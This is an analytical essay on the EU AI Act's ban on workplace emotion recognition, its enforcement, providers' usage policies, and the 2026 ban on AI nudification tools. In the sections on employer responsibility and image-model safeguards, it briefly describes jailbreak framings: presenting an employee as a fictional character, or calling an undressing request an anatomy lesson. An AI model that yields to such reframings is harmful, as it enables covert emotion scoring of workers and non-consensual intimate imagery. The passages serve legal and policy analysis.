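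The technical examination may matter most for this ban. The Commission reads the ban as prohibiting employers from scoring an employee's mood from a voice, but not from a transcript. An inspector who sees only the manager's screen can't tell whether the software used the voice or the transcript.

Three other kinds of body can act in some cases.

| Body | Cases it can take | Main powers | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
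| National market surveillance authority | Most employers, schools and sellers | Information, inspections, orders and fines, which courts impose in some countries | August 2025 for fines, August 2026 for the Act's full set of powers |
| Data protection authority | Employers and schools that process personal data, under the GDPR | Investigations, orders to stop, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | May 2018 |
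| The Commission's AI Office | Chiefly systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them | Similar to a national authority's | August 2026 |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | The EU's own institutions | Similar to a national authority's, with fines of up to €1.5 million | As for national authorities |

The two dates in the first row explain why accounts differ on when enforcement began. The Act's rules on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for governments to name their authorities. But its chapter on market surveillance, which includes the right to complain, did not apply until a year later. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, citing a Commission statement, that enforcement of the prohibitions would begin on 2 August 2026. In the year between, authorities had to rely on powers in their national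 law. Denmark had such powers, but slower countries may not have.

National authorities could also interpret the ban differently. The German page gives some reason to expect consistency, since it follows the Commission on two disputed points by including intentions in the ban and limiting it to biometric data.

### The maximum fine

The maximum fine for breaching any Article 5 ban is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures for the new deepfake ban, and the same figures apply to the emotion ban. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a firm with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a multinational could face a very large fine for a breach at one small European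 office.

For small and medium-sized companies, the Act uses the lower figure. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that sold mood-scoring software to offices would risk a fine of at most €700,000. When a small company sells to large ones, the customers therefore risk much larger fines than the seller.

These are maximum fines, and an authority setting one has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was deliberate. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is much lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For the firm with €2 billion in turnover, that comes to €20 million, so a firm that had broken the ban badly might be tempted to hide the evidence, though it could face fines for both if it were caught.

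### The Budapest Bank case

The closest precedent for a fine is a Hungarian case from 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. Budapest Bank recorded its customer service calls and used software to pick out keywords in the recordings and estimate the speakers' emotional state from their voices. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back first and to check the quality of its service.

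Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €700,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in the calls. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found that the bank had breached several of the GDPR's main principles and obligations by analysing customers' and employees' emotions.

Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. Budapest Bank relied on its "legitimate interests", a ground that fails if the rights of the people concerned outweigh those interests. The bank had common business reasons, such as keeping customers and handling complaints better. But it had not properly weighed these against people's rights, told callers clearly about the voice analysis, or given them a real chance to object. The authority required a separate weighing for employees, because their subordinate position made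 them vulnerable.

That is close to the argument about power later made in recital 44 of the AI Act. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, since the Hungarian decision cited the EU data protection bodies' joint opinion of June 2021.

Privacy law was enough here because it covers all personal data and requires the organisation to justify what it does with that data. The authority did not need to show that the software was inaccurate, that anyone had lost a job because of it, or that a voice recording was biometric data.

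The AI Act still gives employees more protection in a case like this. Under the GDPR, a bank could try again with better paperwork, clearer notices and a more careful weighing of interests, but the emotion ban would stop it from analysing its agents' voices for emotion unless it had a medical or safety reason. The GDPR also mainly binds the organisation that decides how to use the data, so the Hungarian order did not stop the software's supplier from selling the same product to another bank. The AI Act also forbids supplying such a system for use on staff.

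The bank's customers, whom the emotion ban does not cover, would still depend largely on the GDPR.

Data protection authorities may remain the more likely enforcers even in cases involving employees, because they have been investigating companies under the GDPR since 2018. The Danish authority has made monitoring employees with new technology, including AI, a supervision priority for 2026, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The Danish Data Protection Agency steps up supervision of employee monitoring*. If an inspection found software that scored staff for anger, the authority could act under the GDPR without waiting for the agency that enforces the emotion ban.

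### How breaches come to light

Emotion software is harder for a regulator to find than a dangerous toy, which it can buy in a shop. The software runs inside a company, often on someone else's server, and only managers may see the scores. A call handler who misses out on a promotion has no particular reason to suspect that emotion scores from their calls played a part.

Emotion inference may also be a small part of a product that the company bought for something else. If a meeting transcriber can infer emotions, the purchase records will show only a transcription tool. An administrator could switch the feature on for a month and off before anyone asked. Unless the software kept a log of its settings, an inspector might find no evidence of its use except any scores the company had saved.

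The deepfake ban covers a much more visible product. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users through their platforms. Those questions may rest on other EU laws, but they were possible because anyone can search an app store, whereas outsiders cannot inspect the settings of a company's call-centre software.

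Works councils are elected bodies that represent employees inside a company, and in some countries they can check things a regulator can't. A German employer needs its works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council may also bring in an outside expert when it has to assess AI. It could insist that the mood feature stay off and that the employer show it the settings log every few months. This could prevent a breach that a fine would only punish afterwards. But many smaller companies have no works council, and some councils may not know to ask about the feature.

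**Notices to staff.** The Act requires employers to tell people about emotion recognition, which should reveal which employers believe they have a medical or safety reason for using it. Staff or their union can then dispute that reason. An employer who knows its system is illegal is unlikely to announce it.

**Complaints.** Anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the software has never analysed them. A union could therefore complain based on a sales brochure. People who complain under the GDPR about the use of their own data have stronger rights. The data protection authority must tell them the outcome, and they can go to court if it ignores them. An employee who suspects voice analysis can also use the GDPR to ask the employer for a copy of their data, which should include any emotion scores. Such scores would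 be strong evidence for either authority.

Product pages and release notes often show that a feature exists, but not who uses it. The vendor of a cloud service may well be able to see which customers have switched it on. An authority could learn more by asking one vendor for a list of its European customers with the feature enabled than by visiting dozens of offices. In Denmark, a misleading answer to such a request would itself be an offence.

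### The public record by December 2026

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have authorities that can enforce the emotion ban, and a count would depend on what qualifies as a working authority. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not named a national supervisor for the AI rules that had just begun to apply, and that Danes had no way to complain about breaches of them. Denmark had been the first country to pass an implementing law, but Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that this law covered only the Article 5 bans and that the government planned to extend it as other parts of the Act took effect. A survey of AI Act authorities could therefore have counted Denmark either way, although its authority for the emotion ban had been in place for a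 year.

No fine or order under the emotion ban appears to have become public by early December 2026, 22 months after the ban took effect. But Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the Danish agency had completed its first checks for practices prohibited under Article 5, in telemarketing among other sectors. The choice of sector doesn't show that inspectors were looking for emotion recognition. Telemarketers have an obvious use for software that scores their agents' voices, but they could also use AI to manipulate customers, which a different ban covers. A completed inspection also doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.

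At EU level, attention has been on other parts of the Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) describes a matter involving AI laboratories, not employers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models had only 36 staff in July. Even a much larger unit would rarely deal with an office mood monitor, because national authorities normally handle such cases.

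Authorities have not yet publicly fined an employer, which weakens the deterrent. The lack of public fines doesn't show whether employers are obeying the ban, because the public record would look the same whether they had switched the software off or were using it unnoticed. Some cases may also be hidden, since the Danish law provides for publishing only selected decisions, and a company that disables a feature after a phone call from a regulator may never appear in any record. The Act's full enforcement powers were also only four months old, which is a short time for an investigation, a decision and a fine.

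Inspecting a random sample of call centres every year would give a much better picture of compliance. The European Commission could also use the figures, since it must regularly assess whether to change the list of bans. It sent its report on that question, *Rapport vedtaget i henhold til artikel 112, stk. 1* (2026), to the Council in May 2026, when there were few if any public cases to learn from.

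### Changes by vendors

A ban can also work without fines if companies withdraw their products, but the best-known withdrawals came too early for the emotion ban to have caused them. HireVue, which sells video interview software, said in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, three months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The privacy group EPIC had earlier complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft announced in June 2022, when the draft Act still contained no emotion ban, that it would remove emotion inference from its Face service, citing among other things the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are.

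HireVue's withdrawal also shows how little outsiders may know about a product. When the Commission's later consultation asked for examples of banned systems, respondents still named the company. They may have had the old face analysis in mind, or believed the company inferred emotions in some other way.

There is much less evidence from after the EU adopted the ban. The research software company iMotions responded by advising customers against studies during lectures and exams, but its software can still do the same things. Sellers may also have changed their wording more than their products. If a vendor renamed an "anger" score "tone" but still calculated it from the voice in the same way, its website would suggest that it had withdrawn the feature. Employees would still be scored as before.

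The most convincing evidence of the ban's effect would be a feature that a vendor disabled for workplaces in the EU around February 2025 but kept for similar customers in the United States. A worldwide withdrawal could have many causes, such as poor accuracy, weak sales or bad publicity. Even a withdrawal limited to the EU might be partly due to the GDPR, under which Budapest Bank had already been fined 250 million forints.

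## Applying the ban to general-purpose systems

The emotion ban is easiest to apply to a product with one purpose, such as software that scores call-centre staff for anger. The seller has to describe what the product does, and a regulator can compare that description with the law. An assistant that handles text, sound and video has no single purpose. It can describe the mood of a film character, a customer or an employee, and its provider may not know which of these appears in the material a user uploads.

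A developer can sometimes switch on emotion features with one setting. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* explains how to enable "Affective Dialog", which is meant to make the Gemini model respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. A developer who uses it in a customer helpline is outside the ban, but using the same code in an IT helpdesk for the company's own staff probably breaks the law.

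### What providers must foresee and prevent

Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer who publishes only model weights may therefore fall outside the ban, but a company that turns those weights into a tool that monitors office workers' moods becomes the provider of a banned system. The European Commission applies the bans to general-purpose systems as well as those built for one task, whether people use them directly or build them into other products. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

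The Commission divides responsibility according to what each party controls. It says providers should not supply a system that is "reasonably likely" to break a ban itself or to be used directly to break one. It expects them to build in "effective and verifiable" safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to exclude prohibited practices in their terms of use and to give customers the information they need in their instructions.

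"Reasonably likely" is hard to apply to an assistant with hundreds of millions of users. Some of them will certainly ask about a colleague's mood, but they may make up a tiny share of the total. The guidelines don't settle whether the test depends on the number of breaches, in which case almost every assistant fails, or on the share of users involved, in which case almost none does.

The European Commission asks less of providers where a ban depends on a very specific purpose, and it puts the emotion ban in that group. These providers may have to rely mainly on instructions and on restricting the prohibited use. The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose system that can infer emotions, whose provider may not know where customers will use that function or whether they have a medical or safety reason for using it. The Commission says such providers "may" exclude the banned use in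 their terms, whereas it generally expects providers to do so.

A provider that learns a particular customer is misusing its system has to act. It might learn this from a report, or from its own checks if it runs the system on a platform it controls. The Commission says monitoring may sometimes be appropriate, depending on how the provider supplies the system and what information it has, but this must not become general monitoring of customers' activity.

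A company that processes every request on its own servers can be expected to do more about misuse than one whose customers run the software themselves. This gives providers a reason to check less, because they will then learn of less misuse and have to act less often. The duty to build in safeguards should limit the problem, but the guidelines set no minimum amount of checking.

### Why the employer stays responsible

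Article 5 covers use separately from supply, so a provider's terms of use don't protect an employer that ignores them. The European Commission also expects deployers not to get around a provider's safeguards. If an assistant declines to judge an employee's mood and the manager gets an answer by presenting the employee as a character in a novel, the refusal becomes evidence against the employer.

The exclusion in the terms still helps the provider, because it is evidence of the system's intended purpose and a contractual reason to close an account. But sales material is also evidence of that purpose, so the exclusion would do little for a provider whose sales staff were recommending the same feature to personnel departments.

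The deployer is harder to identify when a manager acts alone. Employees are not deployers while they follow their organisation's procedures and act under its control, but a manager who breaks company rules by uploading recordings to a private account is arguably doing neither. The manager might then be the deployer, because the exemption for personal use doesn't cover professional activity. An employer with no rule about uploads would find it harder to blame the manager.

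### What the providers' own policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to infer "an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings" unless necessary for medical or safety reasons. The clause closely follows the EU's emotion ban, but it also covers non-biometric data and applies outside Europe. An employer in Texas who asks ChatGPT which employees sound resentful in their emails appears to break the clause. On 29 January 2025, four days before the EU's bans began to apply, OpenAI revised its policies to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", although the changelog doesn't list the clauses that changed.

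A separate help page, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, lists the eight original bans and tells customers not to use OpenAI's services for any of them. It mentions "certain technical safeguards" without describing them, and says OpenAI expects customers to comply with the law themselves.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes further by forbidding customers in any setting to build or support "emotional recognition systems or techniques" that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists the policy's effective date as 12 November 2026. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Updating our usage policy*, gave interrogation as its example of a forbidden use. It is unclear whether a manager who asks one question is using a "technique".

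Anthropic also allows analysis of aggregated or anonymised data and analysis that people have agreed to, such as in fraud checks and consumer apps. Signed consent forms do not exempt an employer from the AI Act's ban, because consent is not one of its exceptions, and Anthropic separately forbids illegal uses. When Anthropic's models help to evaluate a worker's performance or behaviour, a qualified person must review the recommendation and the worker must be told that AI was involved.

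Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) in December 2024, before the EU's bans applied. The policy doesn't mention emotions, but it forbids illegal activity, using biometrics without legally required consent, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. A European employer who breaks the emotion ban therefore also breaks Google's policy, but would have to know the law to realise it.

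### How a provider could notice a breach

All three companies look for misuse. Anthropic says its Safeguards Team can warn customers, limit their use or close their accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a mix of automated systems and human review, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions. The page's examples of misuse don't involve emotions, and none of the three companies' policies gives figures for enforcement against emotion inference.

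A provider can probably detect that someone wants to know how a person feels, but detecting that the person is the user's employee is much harder. The provider of an assistant can learn both from a question such as "Who in my team is unhappy?", which gives it an advantage over the seller of a traditional anger detector. However, a company that connects its own software to a model may send only a recording and an instruction to rate the speaker's anger from 0 to 10.

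Human reviewers could not check every suspicious request. If one request in 10,000 broke the ban, a million requests would include 100 breaches. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the other requests would flag 95 breaches and about 10,000 permitted requests. It would take less work for the assistant to ask whether the people in the video work for the user, and to decline if they do. A manager could lie, but would then find it hard to claim that the breach was an honest mistake.

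Business customers can also limit what a provider sees. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google stores flagged prompts for up to 30 days, and its staff may read them and ask the customer for clarification. Asking the customer suits the emotion ban, since the customer knows whose voice is in the recording. But customers can ask to opt out of the logging.

Closing an account is quicker than a regulator's investigation and works across borders, but it is a much weaker penalty than a fine because the employer can move to another provider or run an open model on its own computers. It also does little for the employees. OpenAI lets people report misuse, but employees can't report a question if they don't know it was asked.

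### One team, two uploads

Suppose a manager uploads a month of a team's video calls to an assistant and asks who is unhappy. The assistant names two people, citing their flat voices and lack of smiles. On the European Commission's reading, this is illegal because the employer is using an AI system to infer emotions from faces and voices at work without a medical or safety reason. It doesn't matter that the manager asked only once, that the answer may be wrong or that the manager wanted to help.

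The manager then pastes in the team's chat logs and asks the same question. The assistant names the same two people because their messages have become short and sarcastic. On the Commission's reading, the ban doesn't apply, because written text is not biometric data.

The second answer may well be more accurate, since analysing words worked better than analysing faces in the small study of people talking with a robot. The two employees would also have the same reason to object, because either way their manager has learned something they had not chosen to reveal.

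Small changes can alter the result. The ban applies again if the chat logs include voice messages and the assistant analyses how they sound. It probably doesn't apply if the assistant transcribes the video calls and reads only the transcripts. The manager may have no way of knowing whether the assistant analysed the calls themselves or only the transcripts, and the assistant's later explanation may not be reliable evidence.

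| Rule | Video calls | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| The emotion ban, as the Commission reads it | Forbidden | Allowed |
| OpenAI's policy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's policy | Forbidden in the EU, because it is illegal there | Forbidden if one question counts as a "technique", unless the staff have agreed |
| Google's policy | Forbidden in the EU, because it is illegal there | Forbidden if it breaks another law or counts as monitoring without consent |

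### Other law that covers the chat logs

The GDPR matters most among the other laws that still apply. Like Budapest Bank, the employer would need a legal ground for the analysis and would have to notify staff clearly. If it relied on its legitimate interests, it would also have to properly weigh them against employees' rights. A manager who pastes in the logs on a whim has probably done none of this.

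Horiuchi adds that the GDPR may give a score extra protection if it reveals health or other information the law lists as sensitive. A score of "depressed" might reveal health information, though "unhappy" probably doesn't. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An employer can't avoid this rule by having a manager approve whatever the assistant suggests, because guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection regulators requires a reviewer with real authority and competence.

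Employment law may apply as well. According to the Commission, employers that introduce emotion recognition under the medical or safety exception must consult workers or their representatives, and they may have to do the same for text analysis. The AI Act also permits collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does, so a union could negotiate a ban on mood analysis of staff messages.

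The EU's platform work directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, already has a ban that is not limited to biometric data. It forbids digital platforms to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state. If a courier works through such a platform, their messages to it are therefore better protected than an office worker's messages to a manager.

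The AI Act's high-risk rules may also apply, because they cover systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The Commission notes that a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose and so makes it high-risk. From December 2027, an employer that ran the chat analysis every week to prepare appraisals could take on those obligations, though asking a single question probably would not have the same effect.

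### A trigger that ignores the source

Horiuchi's proposal of August 2026 would give chat logs specific protection. In its example, two job applicants are scored as "emotionally unstable", one from brain signals and the other from text. Everything else is the same, including the score's accuracy range, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the result, so Horiuchi would apply the same rules to both.

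The rules would apply when three conditions are met:

- Technology produces or substantially shapes a result, such as a score, label or alert.
- Someone presents or uses the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is psychologically disposed.
- The result can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person.

The rules apply even if the result is false or is renamed "engagement" or "risk". Horiuchi then uses seven questions to sort each case into one of three tiers of duty or a category of practices forbidden by default. Each tier adds duties to those of the previous one.

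| Level | When it applies | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No higher level applies, as when people track their own mood in an app | Explain the limits of the result, give notice and allow deletion |
| Tier 2 | Recording is invasive or continuous, for example, or the person is vulnerable | Show that the measure is valid, obtain renewable permission and offer correction |
| Tier 3 | The result affects a major decision, refusing would cost the person something important, or an error would be serious and hard to reverse | Validate the tool for its actual use and have it independently reviewed |
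| Forbidden by default | A system acts on someone in a substantial way without consent, or someone secretly or coercively infers a core attribute, such as mental health, for a major decision or manipulation | Stop, unless a narrow legal exception applies |

Both applicants fall into Tier 3 because the employer uses the score to decide whom to hire. Brain signals would bring extra duties only if collecting them added risks, for example by requiring an implant. The employer would have to tell applicants what part the score played and let a human reviewer override it. Where feasible, it would also have to offer an equivalent process that doesn't use the software.

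The manager's chat logs would probably reach Tier 3 as well, since employees can't stop using the team chat without harming their position at work. Few managers could validate an assistant for this purpose or arrange an independent review, so the rules would effectively forbid the casual question. If the manager secretly looked for signs of depression to decide whom to dismiss, the rules would forbid it by default. The video-call use would stay illegal, because Horiuchi would keep existing bans alongside the new duties.

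The maker of a general-purpose model would not have to validate every use, but its duties would grow if it designed or marketed the emotion function, knew of a specific foreseeable use, or controlled an important safeguard. The Commission divides responsibility in a similar way.

Horiuchi's duties also don't depend on whether the software works. Horiuchi cites a study by Peters and Matz in which two older language models estimated people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates correlated weakly with the people's own answers, at an average of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. An employer who relied on such poor estimates could wrong an applicant, but a much more accurate model would let the employer learn things the applicant wanted to keep private.

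### The objection about ordinary communication

To address the objection that such a broad trigger would cover everyday messages, Horiuchi excludes, among other things, judgments people make without technology, next-word prediction, and personalisation based only on choices people have expressed or conduct the system has observed. A spelling assistant is outside the rules unless it builds a psychological profile. A model's general ability to infer emotions doesn't trigger the rules by itself.

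These exclusions work well for a spelling assistant but less well for a general-purpose one. Suppose an employee asks, "Does Maria's email sound annoyed?" The assistant's answer meets all three conditions because it describes what a named person feels and the employee treats it as evidence. An assistant also meets them if, without being asked about feelings, it mentions in a summary of a long discussion that one participant seemed frustrated.

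Most such cases would probably fall into Tier 1, but even its light duties fit them badly. The duty to give notice could mean telling Maria that a colleague had asked about her email. Applying it to everyone who uses an assistant to read their messages would produce a vast number of notices that protect almost nobody. The objection therefore succeeds against Tier 1, at least where one colleague asks about another. It is much weaker against Tier 3, where somebody with power over a person's job uses the result.

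Horiuchi considers regulating only harmful activities the most serious alternative, and accepts that it is the better approach wherever a law can define the harmful act directly and make somebody responsible for it. This seems possible at work. A law could forbid employers to use AI to assess their employees' emotions, whatever data they used. It would cover the manager's chat logs, and could exempt the question about Maria if she and the person asking were equals. But it would not cover a company that compiled psychological profiles before any employer bought them, and Horiuchi's rules would add most in that case.

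Simply removing the biometric limit from the emotion ban would worsen the problem of ordinary communication. A supervisor who asked an AI system whether an employee's email sounded annoyed could then expose the company to the Act's highest fines. OpenAI's clause is already that broad, but the harshest penalty OpenAI can usually impose is closing the customer's account.

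## Bans triggered by intent, profession or output

The provider of a general-purpose assistant often can't tell whether a voice in a recording belongs to an employee, so it can't tell whether a ban on workplace uses applies. Legislatures have tried other triggers. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes depends on what a system generates, wherever someone uses it. A Texas law bans some systems based on what their makers intend, and an Illinois law limits what therapists may do with AI. California legislators kept the workplace as their trigger and added a list of forbidden technologies, but none of their main workplace bills became law in 2025.

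### How the deepfake ban became law

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk requirements, began as a European Commission proposal to simplify the AI Act, with no new bans. In late December 2025, users of the social media platform X began using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Smalley's *European Council includes ban on nudification tools in its proposal* reports millions of images, while The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands, some showing minors. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January.

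The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a working paper of 5 March that collects comments from 21 governments, includes draft bans from Spain and France. Spain, which called its proposal a "red line", wanted to ban systems that show identifiable people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without their explicit consent. The ban would apply only if the system had the aim or effect of making it look as if the person had really been there, and if it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. France wanted to ban only systems "designed to" generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent.

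The two drafts would have treated Grok differently. Because Grok is a general chatbot, its maker, xAI, could have argued under the French wording that nobody designed it to undress people. Under the Spanish wording, the design would not have mattered, but a regulator would have had to show that Grok had that effect and that harm had resulted or was likely. Spain's draft also covered more than sexual content. A fake video of a politician leaving an addiction clinic could have counted as showing a private context.

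France argued that existing law left a gap, because criminal law mostly acts after the event and the EU's Digital Services Act covers how large platforms spread such material, not the tools that make it. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported a ban, though Belgium did not want it to delay the rest of the Omnibus and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether it belonged there. Finland opposed adding new bans because companies needed the postponement settled well before August. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*, France and Spain won, with reported support from Germany and Slovakia.

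The Council put a ban in its negotiating mandate in March. (Smalley's headline names the European Council, a different body made up of national leaders.) Members of Parliament backed a similar ban the same week, so the two sides already agreed on the principle when the trilogue began. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, replacing amendments it had adopted on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July, just over six months after the Grok images began to spread. By comparison, the emotion ban took about three years from the data protection bodies' request to adoption.

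### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two points to Article 5. The first covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material that shows no real child. The second point has an exception where national law gives someone a right to produce the material, such as when police investigate a crime or testers check whether a system complies with the ban.

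Neither point mentions a place, so a fake nude of a colleague is covered whether someone makes it with an office tool or on a public website. The first ban depends on the consent of the person shown as well as on the output, so the same image can be legal or illegal. Software can't determine from a photograph whether the person consented, just as it can't determine from a voice whether the speaker is an employee. Under the recitals, a system intended for making realistic nudes of real people should therefore come with a reliable way of collecting and proving consent.

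The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, or nudes of people nobody can identify. It allows users to brighten an existing intimate photograph but not to remove more of the person's clothing. In exceptional cases, doctors may generate intimate images to diagnose or treat a patient who can't consent, for instance in an emergency.

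The adopted wording covers systems built for the purpose, as France wanted, and some general systems, as Spain wanted. It leaves out the reference to private contexts. It also leaves out Spain's requirement to prove harm, which makes it easier to enforce than Spain's version would have been.

### What keeps a general image model legal

A provider breaks the new rules in two situations. In the first, generating the banned material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app sold for undressing people. The second matters more for a general image model, and it has two parts:

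- The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, which users can obtain without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

Both parts must be true, so a model isn't illegal just because it can produce such images. The recitals state that the ban should not stop providers from developing that ability.

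The European Union lists possible safeguards but does not require any particular one. A provider could remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, look for patterns of abuse, and give victims a way to report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Because the state of the art advances, an unchanged filter that passes this test in 2026 may fail it two years later.

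Suppose a model refuses to undress a woman in a photograph but does so when the user describes the request as an anatomy lesson. If the trick works repeatedly, the outcome is reproducible and needs no technical modification. The provider should have anticipated such an obvious trick and must fix it once someone reports it. If a stranger instead downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and retrains it on pornography, that probably counts as significant technical modification, though the law doesn't define the term. Under the recitals, what a provider must correct also depends on how it released the system, since it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

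It is unclear how much failure the standard allows. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital also allows those that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A service that generates 100 million images a month and fails once in a million would produce 100 banned images in that time. The Commission may settle this in its guidelines, but the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes these as a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. As with the original bans, companies had to comply before they had final guidance.

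A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. A fashion company that generates swimwear advertisements using a model with weak safeguards does not break the ban, even if the model once produces a nude by accident. But a business does break it by getting around a model's strong safeguards to produce a nude.

The rule on use probably misses many of the people who make these images. The Act's exemption for personal use is likely to cover a pupil who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image. The ban therefore relies mainly on restricting providers, although criminal law may apply to the pupil.

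That is a much heavier burden than providers carry under the emotion ban, where the Commission accepts that sellers of general-purpose systems may have to rely mostly on instructions and contract terms. The difference makes practical sense because an image filter can look for nudity without knowing who the user is or where they work, but no filter can reliably recognise that the person in a video reports to the person who uploaded it.

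### EDRi's objection and the reply

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by the digital rights network and eight other organisations, accepts that the harms are severe but objects to the way legislators added the ban. Under Article 112 of the Act, the Commission reviews the list of prohibited practices every year and can propose changes. EDRi argues that this route would have allowed a proper assessment and public consultation, particularly with the people affected. Legislators instead used a law meant to make technical simplifications.

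EDRi also suspects that the ban made a deregulatory package look protective. The same law postponed the high-risk requirements and reduced what some providers must publish about their systems. In a shorter statement, *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi complains that legislators added this ban but left emotion recognition legal when authorities use it on migrants.

The regulation's recitals contain a reply, although they don't mention EDRi. They state that Article 5 is already subject to review under Article 112, and that the spread of nudification apps since 2024 created an "urgent need" for an explicit ban. They add that the ban addresses problems in implementing the Act by clarifying what providers and deployers must do. This last reason is weak because a new ban gives companies another rule to implement.

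Urgency is a much better reason. After a review under Article 112, Parliament and the Council would still have had to negotiate a separate law. The Commission sent its 2026 review to the Council in May, the same month as the deal, so a separate law would almost certainly have come later. But urgency doesn't explain why there was no proper consultation on the wording, since the Grok images appeared more than four months before the deal, which left time for a short one.

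Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defends the ban by saying that removing images after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the EU was now "stopping it at source", according to TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Both are good arguments for banning the tools, but they don't address the complaint about procedure. That complaint also matters for the emotion ban, because legislators who can add a prohibited practice through a simplification law could remove one the same way.

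EDRi also objects to the wording. It fears that nervous providers will block too much, affecting sex workers, sexual health information, security research and adults who make sexual images with consent. The recitals describe the ban as "closely tailored" to realistic images of identifiable people who haven't consented. The ban is fairly narrow, but EDRi could still be right. A provider risks a fine of up to 7% of turnover for blocking too little and no fine under this ban for blocking too much, so its safest choice is to refuse every realistic nude.

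EDRi argues that providers should not be liable simply because someone can jailbreak a general-purpose system, that is, trick it into bypassing its safeguards. Under the final text of the law, that possibility alone does not make a provider liable either, but providers must take foreseeable tricks into account. A provider whose filter fails against a well-known jailbreak phrase could be liable.

### Ways around a ban on output

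*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), published two months before the ban took effect, shows where the ban may fall short. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women members. The count of 50 includes weak links, such as a search result whose page no longer exists. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online.

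For 22 members, the search found what Shultz and colleagues call gateway websites, which link to a nudification app from a page with the politician's name, biography or portrait. Such a page encourages abuse but doesn't generate any content, so its operator may be neither the provider nor the deployer of an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway websites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want duties for the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that these businesses need, because most of the harm occurs on small websites, many of them outside the EU.

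The Commission has started with the larger companies, but it has questioned Google, Apple and Meta under the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban itself, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court. But in late November, 81 members of Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported.

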